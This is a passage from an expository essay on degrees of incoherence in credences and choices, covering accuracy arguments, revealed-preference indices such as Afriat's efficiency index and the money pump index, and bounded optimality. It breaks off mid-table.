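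### What incoherence costs in accuracy

A person with no interest in betting may still want her credences to be close to the truth. We can score her by giving each true proposition the value 1 and each false one the value 0, then adding up the squared differences between these values and her credences. Suppose she has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. If it rains, her penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and it is the same if it stays dry. Coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate in both cases, with a penalty of 0.50.

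The philosopher James M. Joyce developed this into an argument for coherence in 1998. One set of credences dominates another in accuracy if it is more accurate in every possible state of the world. Under a suitable measure of inaccuracy, every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated by any other set. So if accuracy is what makes credences good, and a rational agent never holds credences that are certain to be worse than some alternative, a rational agent is coherent.

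The argument depends on using a strictly proper score, which means that a coherent agent always expects its own credences to get the lowest penalty. Squared error has this property, but absolute error does not. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain would expect an absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she pretended to be certain of rain, she would expect only 0.3. The requirement is reasonable because a score that rewards people for exaggerating is a poor measure of how good their credences are.

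In the rain example, the accuracy that the agent gives up for certain is 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02, which is exactly its squared distance from coherence. This is no coincidence. If S(c, w) is the penalty for credences c in state w, then

I(c) = max over f of min over w of [S(c, w) − S(f, w)].

The right-hand side is the largest improvement in accuracy that any alternative f would guarantee. The equation holds for every strictly proper score that is continuous and adds up separate penalties for each credence, as long as we measure distance by the extra penalty that an agent with the coherent credences would expect from having the incoherent ones instead. For squared error, this is the squared Euclidean distance.

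The rain example shows why no replacement can guarantee a larger improvement. Someone with credences 0.5 and 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.50 from her own credences and more from any others. She expects a penalty of 0.52 from the pair 0.6 and 0.6, so she expects no replacement for that pair to improve on it by more than 0.02. If a replacement were certain to improve on it by more than 0.02, she would expect an improvement of more than 0.02, so no such replacement exists.

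### Is it always better to be less incoherent?

Most people cannot become fully coherent, so they need a reason to get closer. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, provide one. Let c* be the nearest coherent credences to c, and let someone move a fraction λ of the way towards them:

c_λ = (1 − λ)c + λc*, with λ greater than 0 and at most 1.

If the score is also convex, as squared error is, the new credences are less incoherent and more accurate in every possible state. For example, an agent that moves halfway from credences of 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.505 whatever the weather, which is lower than the penalty it started with.

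The theorem covers only movement straight towards the nearest coherent credences. Suppose the agent instead moves to credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.15 in no rain. Its squared distance from coherence falls from 0.02 to 0.00125, but its penalty if it doesn't rain rises from 0.52 to about 1.53, because it is now much more confident of rain.

The measure of distance also has to match the score used for accuracy. If an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, then 0.6 and 0.4 is one of the nearest coherent pairs by Manhattan distance. Moving there protects the agent from Dutch books but does not always make it more accurate. If there is no rain, its squared error rises from 0.52 to 0.72.

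To say that less incoherence is always better, we need a further principle, known as graded accuracy dominance. It holds that one set of credences is in some sense better than another if its maximum guaranteed loss of accuracy is smaller. Because this loss equals the distance from coherence, the principle is equivalent to the claim that every reduction in distance is an improvement of some kind.

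An analogy with money gives the principle some support. Suppose one person chooses a lottery ticket over another that would pay at least $90 more whatever happens. A second person passes up a ticket that is certain to pay only $1 more than his. The first person seems to have chosen worse, even though her ticket may turn out to pay more than his. I find this persuasive as a judgement about waste, but it gives us no reason to use either person's credences to make predictions.

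### Coherent and wrong

A coherent agent can easily be less accurate than an incoherent one. If it rains, someone with credence 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in no rain gets a penalty of 1.28, more than twice that of the agent with 0.6 and 0.6. This is consistent with the accuracy argument, which compares an incoherent agent with one particular alternative, not every coherent one. But it makes a low degree of incoherence weak evidence of accuracy. Thorstad (2021) goes further, arguing in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited abilities systematically have to choose between ways of thinking that promote coherence and ways that promote accuracy.

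Konek shows that becoming less incoherent can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose Joshua has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails, although he knows that the chance of heads is 0.2. He uses his credence in heads to choose between two bets. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails. The second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With credence 0.2 in heads, he correctly chooses the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average, compared with 3.8 for the first. Moving straight towards the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, makes him harder to exploit and more accurate however the coin lands, but he switches to the worse bet once his credence in heads passes one third.

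Joshua's mistake is to ignore what he knows about the coin. His expected squared error is 0.68 with his original credences, 0.50 with the nearest coherent pair, and 0.32 with the pair that matches the chances, 0.2 and 0.8. In a passage that Konek quotes, Joyce points out that saying one option dominates another does not amount to recommending the first. For example, someone who tells you that Churchill, Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok in every season is not advising you to move to Churchill.

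Konek's own remedy replaces vulnerability to Dutch books with a measure of how well credences guide choices over a range of decisions. Strictly proper scores can measure both this and accuracy. He shows that if the two scores are similar enough, at least one way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve both. This preserves the idea that partial progress is worthwhile, but someone with evidence like Joshua's may still do better by taking a different path.

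### Luck in learning

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021), Babic objects that degrees of incoherence can depend on luck. Suppose one person's credences are less incoherent than another's, and both respond to the same new evidence in the same diligent way. Babic thinks their ranking should not reverse merely because of what the evidence turned out to be.

His example concerns a coin whose chance of tails, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1. We can draw an agent's credences about θ as a curve, and they are coherent only if the area under the curve is 1. The first agent's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which rises so steeply near θ = 1 that the area is infinite. The second agent's curve is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, so the second agent is less incoherent.

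They toss the coin once, and each agent multiplies its curve at each value of θ by the probability of the result given that value. After tails, they multiply by θ, and the first agent's area is still infinite. After heads, they multiply by 1 − θ, which turns the first agent's curve into a flat line with an area of exactly 1. The second agent's area falls to about 1.57 in either case. So after heads the first agent is perfectly coherent and has overtaken the second, purely because of how the coin landed.

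This result depends on leaving out the last step of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. That step divides the new credences by their total so that they sum to 1. Without it, even coherent people become incoherent. Suppose you have credence 0.5 that a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and 0.5 that it does so 20 per cent of the time. After you see heads, multiplying each credence by the corresponding chance of heads gives 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. Dividing both by 0.5 gives the correct credences, 0.8 and 0.2.

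Babic leaves out the division because it would erase the incoherence he wants to track. He adds that the division makes no difference to inferences about the coin, which depend only on the relative heights of the curve. If we include it, he argues, the degree of incoherence becomes irrelevant, and all that matters is whether the division is possible. But division repairs only credences with the wrong total, so it would not help someone whose credence in "rainy or cold" is lower than her credence in rain. It is also not clear that luck is a problem if the measure assesses a person's present credences and not how well she reasoned. People can get better credences by luck, just as they can get true beliefs by luck.

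De Bona and Staffel approach learning differently, asking which plans for responding to evidence would add to the loss a bookmaker can already guarantee. Suppose Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 that it will rain and the match will be cancelled, and 0.4 that it will rain and the match will go ahead. Their credence in rain should therefore be 0.8, but it is 0.9, and their credence in no rain is 0.1. If each stake is capped at a dollar, a bookmaker can take 10 cents from either of them.

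If they learn that it is raining, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 that the match will be cancelled, and Clara plans to have credence 0.3. Jane's plan fits one of the nearest coherent sets of credences, so it does not increase the amount she could lose. Clara's plan raises the amount she could lose from 10 cents to 23 cents, because the bookmaker can combine bets made now with bets made after she learns about the rain. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would have been as good as Jane's.

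People who follow such plans end up with coherent credences when the evidence arrives, so luck cannot leave one of them more incoherent than the other. The method applies only to finite lists of credences between 0 and 1, so it does not cover Babic's first agent. De Bona and Staffel offer it for assessing plans, not for making them, because they want to identify what makes a plan good, however the person arrived at it.

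### Correcting one mistake at a time

People who correct their credences one at a time can make them worse overall. This resembles the theory of the second best in economics, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. According to that theory, if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting as many of the others as possible may make things worse.

Suppose the evidence supports credence 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, but someone's credences are 0.3 and 0.6. They sum to 0.9, so they are nearly coherent, with a squared distance from coherence of 0.005. She then reads a reliable forecast and corrects her credence in rain to 0.8, but doesn't think to change the other. Her credences now sum to 1.4, and their squared distance from coherence is 0.08, sixteen times what it was.

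She has nevertheless improved. If the chance of rain is 0.8, her expected squared error falls from 0.73 to 0.48. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.35 and 0.65, would have reduced it only to 0.725. Her original credences were nearly coherent because her two mistakes almost cancelled out in the sum, so correcting only one of them made her less coherent.

Squared error adds up a separate penalty for each credence, so moving any one credence to the value that the evidence supports lowers the expected total, whatever the others are. This is also why Anna, whose credence was stuck at 0.8 when the chance was 0.6, did better by matching her other credence to the chance than she would have by making the pair coherent. The distance from coherence depends on how the credences relate to one another, so it can rise even when each change lowers the expected squared error.

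De Bona and Staffel accept this kind of exception. In their view, minimising added incoherence is a cautious policy for people who don't know where their incoherence comes from. Someone who discovers the error behind it should correct that error, even if another change would bring her closer to coherence.

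## Degrees of incoherence in choice

Few people could write down all their preferences, but economists can infer some of them from what people buy. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she presumably likes the first at least as much, which economists call a revealed preference. A list of purchases can show that someone's preferences conflict, just as a list of credences can show that her beliefs do.

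### When purchases conflict

Suppose Mira spends $10 on fruit each week. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each basket would have cost $8 in the week when she bought the other. In the first week she turned down the apple basket and $2 in change, so she seems to prefer the pear basket. Her choice in the second week implies the opposite preference.

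To state the general rule, let xₜ be the basket that someone buys in round t and pₜ the prices in that round, so that pₜ·xₛ is what basket s would have cost in round t. Her choice directly reveals that she likes xₜ at least as much as xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. Write xₜ R xₛ if a chain of such choices leads from xₜ to xₛ. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that

if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

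Under the axiom, if her choices reveal that she likes one basket at least as much as another, she never buys the second when the first is cheaper. The axiom covers chains, so it also rules out longer cycles, such as the professor's cycle of three contracts.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom exactly when some utility function explains it. A function explains the choices if it never gives a higher value to something she could have afforded than to what she bought. The theorem sets aside functions that rate everything the same, since they would explain any choices at all. It also gives a way to check. The choices satisfy the axiom if and only if there are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that for every pair of rounds

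uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Let uₜ be the utility of the basket Mira bought in round t, and let λₜ be what an extra dollar was worth to her then. Her purchases require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible, so no utility function explains what she bought.

The theorem suits real data because it needs only a finite list of choices. Andrews points out that some classical axioms, such as continuity, have no consequences for a finite list, so no experiment could show that someone had violated them.

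### Measuring the conflict

Afriat later proposed an index now called the Critical Cost Efficiency Index. To compute it, we pretend that the agent had only a fraction e of what she spent in each round, and count a basket as one she turned down only if it cost no more than that. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the conflicts disappear. If we pretend that Mira had $9 each week, the $8 basket is still cheaper than her budget, so her choices still conflict. If we pretend she had $8, that basket costs exactly her budget in both weeks, and her choices fit someone who likes the two baskets equally. Her index is therefore 0.8.

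The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced, is the share of her spending that a trader could extract. A trader could buy the apple basket for $8 in the first week and sell it to Mira for $10 in the second, and do the reverse with the pear basket. He would make $4 from her total spending of $20, so her index is 0.2. For a cycle of n purchases, the index is

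[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

Someone who makes many purchases may have many such cycles, and her overall score is usually the mean or median over all of them, which is hard to compute. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, calculates that 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of ten purchases each, and instead estimates the average from a random sample of cycles. On household grocery data, the estimates came close to those earlier researchers got using only cycles of up to four purchases.

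Other indices do not depend on amounts of money. Houtman and Maks proposed counting the fewest choices we must drop to make the rest consistent, which for Mira is one out of two. The swaps index, from Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, depends on how far down her ranking each choice falls. For any ranking P of the options, we count how many options on each menu P places above the one she chose. The index uses the ranking that makes the total smallest:

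I = min over P of the sum, over all choices, of f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is how often she faced menu A and chose a, as a share of all her choices.

### When the indices disagree

Mira's two main scores, 0.8 and 0.2, sum to 1 only because her two purchases conflict by the same amount. Suppose Tom buys ten apples one week, when apples and pears both cost $1, and ten pears the next, when apples have fallen to 40 cents. His first choice reveals that he likes ten apples at least as much as ten pears. In the second week he could have bought the apples and kept $6, so he violates the axiom. His money pump index is 0.3, but his efficiency index is 1. Ten pears would have cost exactly what he spent in the first week, so the slightest cut in that week's budget removes the first comparison and therefore the conflict.

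Echenique and colleagues construct a similar case with three purchases in which a trader could extract almost everything the person spends, while the efficiency index stays at 1. The index breaks each cycle at its weakest point, so the size of the other conflicts in the cycle does not affect it. Experimenters can avoid exact ties like Tom's. Andrews proves that if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and people spend their whole budgets, a perfect efficiency score almost certainly means the axiom holds.

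The swaps index and the Houtman and Maks index differ in how they measure a single lapse. Suppose a diner follows the same ranking of four dishes all year, except on one evening when all four are on the menu. The Houtman and Maks index counts the choices we have to drop to make her consistent, which is one whether she had her second favourite that evening or her least favourite. The swaps index counts one swap in the first case and three in the second, which seems right if we care about how far her choice fell short of her own preferences. The efficiency index depends on the prices of the dishes, so it can even rank the milder lapse as worse.

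### What a score of 0.8 means

Many papers say that a person with an efficiency index of 0.8 wastes 20 per cent of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some aim she could have achieved for less money. The aim can't be utility, because no utility function fits all her choices. It might be to buy the same baskets. In his example, someone with an index of 0.8 spends $1 on each of two baskets, which would have cost 80 cents and 50 cents if she had bought each at the other's prices. She would then have saved 35 per cent, not 20.

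Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by giving it a more careful interpretation. We try out different utility functions on the agent. For each one, we ask how much less she could have spent in each round and been just as well off. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* puts the idea in a formula, which in terms of the index is

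Afriat's efficiency index measures how close a consumer's purchases come to maximizing a single utility function. Given a utility function, the money wasted on a purchase is the amount spent minus the least that would have bought the same utility at the same prices. Dividing this by the amount spent gives the share wasted. Each utility function is scored by the largest share wasted on any purchase, and the index is one minus the lowest score that any utility function achieves. An index of 0.95 therefore means that, under the best-fitting utility function, the consumer wasted at most 5% of the amount spent on any purchase.

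*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) treats the index as a measure of the worst round, judged by the utility function most favorable to the agent. Whatever sensible utility function we attribute to Mira, she could have been just as well off for about $2 less in at least one week. She did not necessarily lose $2 every week. Echenique accepts this wording, so the dispute is mainly about papers that use "waste" loosely.

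His objection to using the index to compare people is more serious. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two sets of preferences, one that puts 90 per cent of the budget into the first good and one that puts 90 per cent into the second. Over ten periods Alice follows the same set nine times, while Bob alternates. Alice looks far more consistent, but both have an efficiency index of 0.8, because the worst conflict is the same for both. The Houtman and Maks index distinguishes them, since we need to drop only one of Alice's choices but five of Bob's to make the rest consistent.

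In another of Echenique's examples, a person's efficiency index rises as her two sets of preferences move further apart. This example is less convincing because the result depends on measuring the gap by squaring the differences in how she divides her spending. Her two sets of preferences have essentially no purchases in common throughout the example, so if we add up the differences without squaring them, the gap stays the same. Echenique admits that his choice of measure is arbitrary, and the comparison of Alice with Bob does not depend on it.

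There is no natural threshold for acceptable coherence. The economist Hal Varian suggested an index score of 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons", by analogy with statistical significance. Echenique recommends reporting several indices together, which is sensible because they can easily give different results.

### Easy tests

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. Suppose a person with $10 to spend in each of Mira's two weeks picks a random point on each budget line. Her choices conflict only if each basket would have been cheaper in the other week. The baskets on one third of each budget line meet that condition, so the chance of a conflict is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and she passes eight times out of nine without having any preferences. With ten random choices from each budget, her chance of passing falls to about 3 per cent.

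If Mira had $30 in the second week, she could not fail the test. She could not have afforded any basket she bought for $30 in the first week, so her choice that week could not show that she preferred something else to it. Tests on real households often have this weakness because incomes vary more than prices do. Statisticians call a test's ability to detect people who choose incoherently its power.

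Researchers usually estimate a test's power by simulating random choosers, but this can also mislead, because power depends on the kind of inconsistency we want to detect. Echenique describes two pairs of budgets for three goods that are equally hard for a random chooser to pass, because one pair is the other with the goods relabelled. A person who switches between two particular sets of preferences has an efficiency index of about 0.2 on one pair and shows no conflict on the other.

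### How consistent people are

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large experiment in the Netherlands that is a useful benchmark. A summary of the project, *Who is rational?* (2011), gives the sample as 1,182 households. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, along a budget line that a computer drew at random. The most that a participant could put into either account was never above 100, and for at least one account it was 50 or more. Lines drawn this way often cross, which gave the experiment many chances to detect inconsistent choices.

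Scores varied widely. People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, and men were more consistent than women. An increase of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues adjusted for indicators of other differences between households. This is better evidence than Arkes and colleagues found that inconsistency matters outside the laboratory, but it does not show that consistency increases wealth. Wealthier people may be more consistent because they have more practice at dividing money between accounts. The comparison also treats equal differences in score as equal differences in consistency, which Echenique's examples give reason to doubt.

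Echenique and colleagues studied two years of food shopping by 494 American households and found that 396 violated the axiom. But the violations were mostly small, with a typical money pump index of about 6 per cent, or $12.80 a month. The study could not rule out that all the households were consistent and that errors in the recorded prices produced the violations. Its test tends to favour judging households consistent, so this is weak evidence that people shop consistently. The findings do show that counting the households that violate the axiom exaggerates how inconsistent their shopping is.

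### Choices that vary while preferences don't

A person may choose differently on two occasions even though her preferences have not changed. Economists represent this with random utility. Each option has a fixed value, a random disturbance is added at each choice, and the person takes the option with the highest total. The disturbance might be a lapse of attention or a passing mood. In the most common version, the chance that she chooses a over b is

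1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

Suppose a person values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0. She chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, coffee over water 73 per cent, and tea over water 88 per cent. If we ask her each question once, her three answers form a cycle about one time in eight, even though her underlying values are consistent.

Offering the same choices many times distinguishes noise from a real cycle. The tea drinker will usually choose tea over water, whereas the professor with cyclic preferences will usually make each of the three choices that form her cycle. In a random utility model whose values and disturbances don't depend on the menu, adding an option can never make someone more likely to choose an option that was already there. Sen's polite guest breaks this rule, because he declines the first apple when it is the only one but may take it when there is a second.

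In this model, however, choices depend only on differences in value relative to the noise, so a careless person with strong preferences can choose just like a careful person with weak ones. The order of a person's preferences is easier to recover than their strength. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the ranking behind the swaps index matches the true ranking in a wide range of models where people make random mistakes.

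### When the goal changes

Choices can also vary because people pursue different goals on different occasions. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which students chose between a job with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days of holiday and one with $36,500 and 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. Later they had to name the salary at which a job with 5 days of holiday would be as good as the first job. Most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with the longer holiday.

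Kim argues that people construct many of their preferences for the decision in front of them. Nobody can have coherent preferences about everything that might ever matter, so he rejects that as a requirement and grades rationality by level:

- A person is first-order rational if her preferences in a decision are coherent and fit the goal she has adopted for it.
- She is second-order rational if she chose that goal well. Someone who cares only about money may be indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, even though one of them comes with a flogging. His preferences fit his goal, but he should have chosen a broader goal.
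- She is third-order rational if she has a coherent strategy for choosing goals across a group of decisions. The students may have been rational each time they answered, but they had no such strategy. Kim calls such people flip-floppers.

The group of decisions may be small or large, and may span different times. A person can therefore be consistent about her lunches this week but not about her career, so rationality is a matter of degree. On this view, Mira may have shopped sensibly in both weeks, and her score of 0.8 reflects a fault in how she chose her goals from one week to the next.

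This account is reasonable for people who can tell us what they were trying to do. It is too lenient if the choices are our only evidence, because we can explain any two conflicting purchases by supposing that the goal changed in between. We therefore need to know something about the agent's goals before we can use Kim's grades.

### Testing beliefs and preferences together

An agent can satisfy Afriat's condition (GARP) even though no single set of beliefs can explain its bets. Suppose Leo buys tickets that pay $3 if it rains and tickets that pay $3 if it stays dry. On the first occasion, rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets cost $1, and he spends $10 on 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. On the second occasion, the prices are reversed, and he spends $100 on 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones. His choices satisfy GARP because he could not have afforded the second purchase with the $10 he spent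 on the first occasion.

But on the first occasion Leo bought more rain tickets although they cost twice as much. If an extra dollar is never worth more to him when he is richer, this makes sense only if he thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, on the second occasion he thought rain at most half as likely as dry weather. If he had no new information about the weather, his bets on the two occasions conflict.

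The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito generalised this reasoning in 2015. Let μ(s) be the agent's credence in state s, such as rain, and xₜ(s) the amount it will receive in that state from its purchases in round t. An agent that maximises expected utility buys tickets for each state until the last dollar spent on each is equally valuable, so

μ(s)u′(xₜ(s)) = λₜpₜ(s),

where u′ is the value of a little more money. If one payoff is larger than another, u′ is no higher for the larger one, which limits how the two prices can compare. We can multiply several such comparisons together. If every state and every round appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, the unknown μ and λ cancel. What remains is a condition on the prices alone:

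the product of (price for the larger payoff / price for the smaller payoff) ≤ 1.

Leo's two comparisons give 2/1 × 2/1 = 4, so he fails the condition. As Andrews reports, Echenique and Saito proved that an agent's choices meet this condition for every such set of comparisons exactly when some credences and utility function of this kind explain them all. Andrews turns the condition into a score by shrinking the larger payoff in each comparison until the conflict disappears. Leo's larger payoffs are twice his smaller ones, so he scores 0.5.

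A person can fail this test without being unreasonable. Leo may need money more in some kinds of weather than in others, and Echenique and Saito have a weaker condition that allows for this. A person may also reasonably dislike betting on unknown odds, which expected utility theory does not permit.

Passing the test, however, shows only that some beliefs and some goal fit the choices. Andrews warns that both "could be terrible". In one version of Echenique's story about Alice, one set of her preferences leads her to buy mostly bread and cheese, and the other mostly knives and ropes. If she always bought knives and ropes, all her scores would be perfect.

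## Making the best use of limited computation

Bounded optimality is a standard of rationality that compares an agent with the best its own hardware could do, rather than with an ideal that no agent can reach. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that does best in its environment, among all the programs its hardware can run. Savage's bettor, who declines to compute a remote digit of π, may well meet this standard even though her credences are incoherent.

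### From the best choice to the best way of choosing

When economists work out a person's best choice, they treat things such as her income and the prices she faces as fixed. In 1955, Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed treating her limited ability to calculate the same way. How fast a person can think limits what she can do, just as an animal's top speed limits what it can do.

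Simon suggested that people often simplify a decision by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and taking the first satisfactory option they find. He later called this satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before he sees the next, so this rule can be reasonable even if another buyer would pay $25,000.

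The right threshold depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs the seller $1,250. If he has an offer of $15,000, the next has an even chance of being higher, and if it is, it will be $2,500 higher on average. Waiting therefore gains him an average of $1,250, which equals its cost, so $15,000 is the best threshold. Few sellers could do this calculation, and fewer would know the range of offers. But in a 1953 draft of the paper, Simon suggested that people raise their thresholds when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are hard to find. A seller who does this may reach a sensible threshold without calculating it.

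Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could go about 10²⁴ ways. A player can greatly reduce the computation by looking for a clearly winning position and then checking only whether the opponent can prevent it. In the two positions Simon tried, this meant examining fewer than 100 lines of play.

Unlike Simon, I. J. Good, the statistician who replied to Savage, offered a general criterion for which simplifications are best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour uses up resources. He later defined a second type of rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". For a chess player with a time limit, this means doing whichever calculations lead to the best move within the limit.

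But working out which calculations those are may be harder than choosing the move, as Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They propose looking for the best program for all the decisions the agent will face, rather than the best deliberation for each decision. A program that wastes effort on some moves can still be the best if finding out where to save effort would take more effort than it saved.

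### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian define a bounded-optimal program as

l* = the program l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E).

- M is the machine, which runs a program one step at a time. It can execute only so many instructions in a step, so the program may still be working when something else happens.
- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^67,108,864 programs, of which a much smaller number play legal chess.
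- E is the environment, which determines what the agent perceives and how its actions change the world. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average over them.
- V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program does not have to contain it.

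The definition accounts for time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. No program in L_M can play perfectly under tournament rules, but at least one must play at least as well as all the others.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. Suppose such a machine has three methods of reading an address. A correctly sorted letter is worth 10, and each second taken subtracts 0.4.

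| Time taken | Letters sorted correctly | Value of correct sorting | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 70% | 7.0 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 seconds | 80% | 8.0 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 seconds | 85% | 8.5 | 1.6 | 6.9 |

The machine should use the two-second method. The four-second method's greater accuracy adds 0.5 in value, but its extra running time loses 0.8. Russell and Subramanian prove that, among programs that run such methods in a fixed order, the best runs only the method with the highest q − ct, where q is the method's quality, t is its running time in seconds, and c is the value lost per second.

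A different environment can require a different program. If taking longer carries no penalty but the next letter always arrives after five seconds, the machine should use the four-second method, since it is the most accurate one that finishes in time. Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine must then act on its best answer so far. It should run all three methods, starting with the quickest. They finish after 1, 3 and 7 seconds, and the machine sorts 71.5 per cent of letters correctly. The best single method would sort only 64 per cent correctly, because the machine would more often have no answer when the next letter came.

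### Good methods with incoherent results

Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by its behavior and do not require it to reason logically, so a bounded-optimal agent can have incoherent preferences. The professor's cycle of three contracts is an example. Each step down in rank pays $500 more, and she would have these preferences if she followed the simple rule of choosing the more prestigious post when salaries differ by less than $600 and the higher-paying post otherwise.

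This rule saves her from weighing prestige against money. Amos Tversky suggested in 1969 that a method that violates transitivity may be better once we account for the effort of evaluating the options. Whether the professor's rule is the best she could use depends on how often she meets people like the dean, who would exploit it.

A good method can also lead to a poor choice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone who searches for a hotel room near a conference and books the first one under $150 that is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so he would defend her booking. Thorstad thinks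 that she searched rationally but booked irrationally. His view explains why she would probably change her booking if someone told her about the better room, but could still search the same way next time.

### Explaining human biases

Psychologists have adapted bounded optimality to study people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out the most developed version, and they list several close relatives, including the philosopher Thomas Icard's "boundedly rational analysis". They assume that people use the mental strategy h that maximises

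E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h],

where E stands for the expected value and the cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. This is the letter-sorting rule applied to the mind.

Their method has five steps, which we can illustrate with a common experiment. Participants watch moving dots and judge whether more are moving left or right. They work at their own pace, and the experimenters reward them for scoring as many points per second as they can.

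1. Describe the problem and its ideal solution. Here the problem is to identify the main direction from noisy evidence.
2. Propose which mental operations people could use, what these cost, and what accuracy is worth. Participants can add up evidence from moment to moment, but time spent on one judgement delays the next.
3. Find the best strategy that uses those operations. In this case it is to keep adding up evidence until one direction is ahead by a set amount. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated in 2006 which amount earns the most points per second.
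4. Compare the strategy's predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions if the predictions are wrong and repeat the process, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Participants waited for too much evidence. This is surprising because research on judgement has often concluded that people think too little and decide too quickly. The result contradicts the prediction that people use the best strategy, but it shows that researchers can use the theory to identify which way people err.

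The approach does better at explaining why adding an option can make people more likely to choose one they already had, which standard random utility models rule out. Lieder and Griffiths cite a model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which this can happen because people attend to information only when it is worth the effort.

For example, suppose that on Saturdays Nadia can see a film, which is worth 6 to her, or go for a walk, which is worth 10 if it is dry and 0 if it rains. The chance of rain is 50%, and the effort of checking the forecast subtracts 3. If she checks, she will walk on dry days and see a film on wet ones, which is worth 8 on average, or 5 after subtracting the effort. So she always sees a film without checking.

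Then a friend offers to take her canoeing on a stream that fills only when it rains. Canoeing is worth 20 to her if it rains and −20 if it is dry. Now checking is worthwhile, because she can canoe on wet days and walk on dry ones, for an average of 15, or 12 after subtracting 3 for checking. The offer has made her go for a walk half the time, though she never did before and her preferences haven't changed.

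Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present the approach mainly as a way to build models of the mind, so its successes are not yet evidence that people generally think as well as they could.

### Does choosing how to think require more thinking?

If thinking uses limited resources, so does choosing how to think, and so does choosing how to make that choice. Thorstad illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick an amount, or first choose a method for picking it, or first choose a method for choosing that method, and so on without end. It seems she cannot act rationally until she has solved infinitely many problems.

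Some economists look for a limit to this series of problems and call an action rational if it follows from the best option there. Thorstad objects that people with limited minds do not face infinite chains of problems. The philosopher Jon Elster thought that at some level a person should stop deliberating and accept something satisfactory, which is called satisficing. Thorstad replies that this assumes what we need to explain, since satisficing also involves choices, such as where to set the threshold for what is satisfactory.

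The letter-sorting machine shows that a higher level of thinking can be worth the computation it uses. Suppose half the letters are typed and half are handwritten. The averages over both kinds are the same as before.

| Time taken | Typed letters correct | Net value | Handwritten letters correct | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
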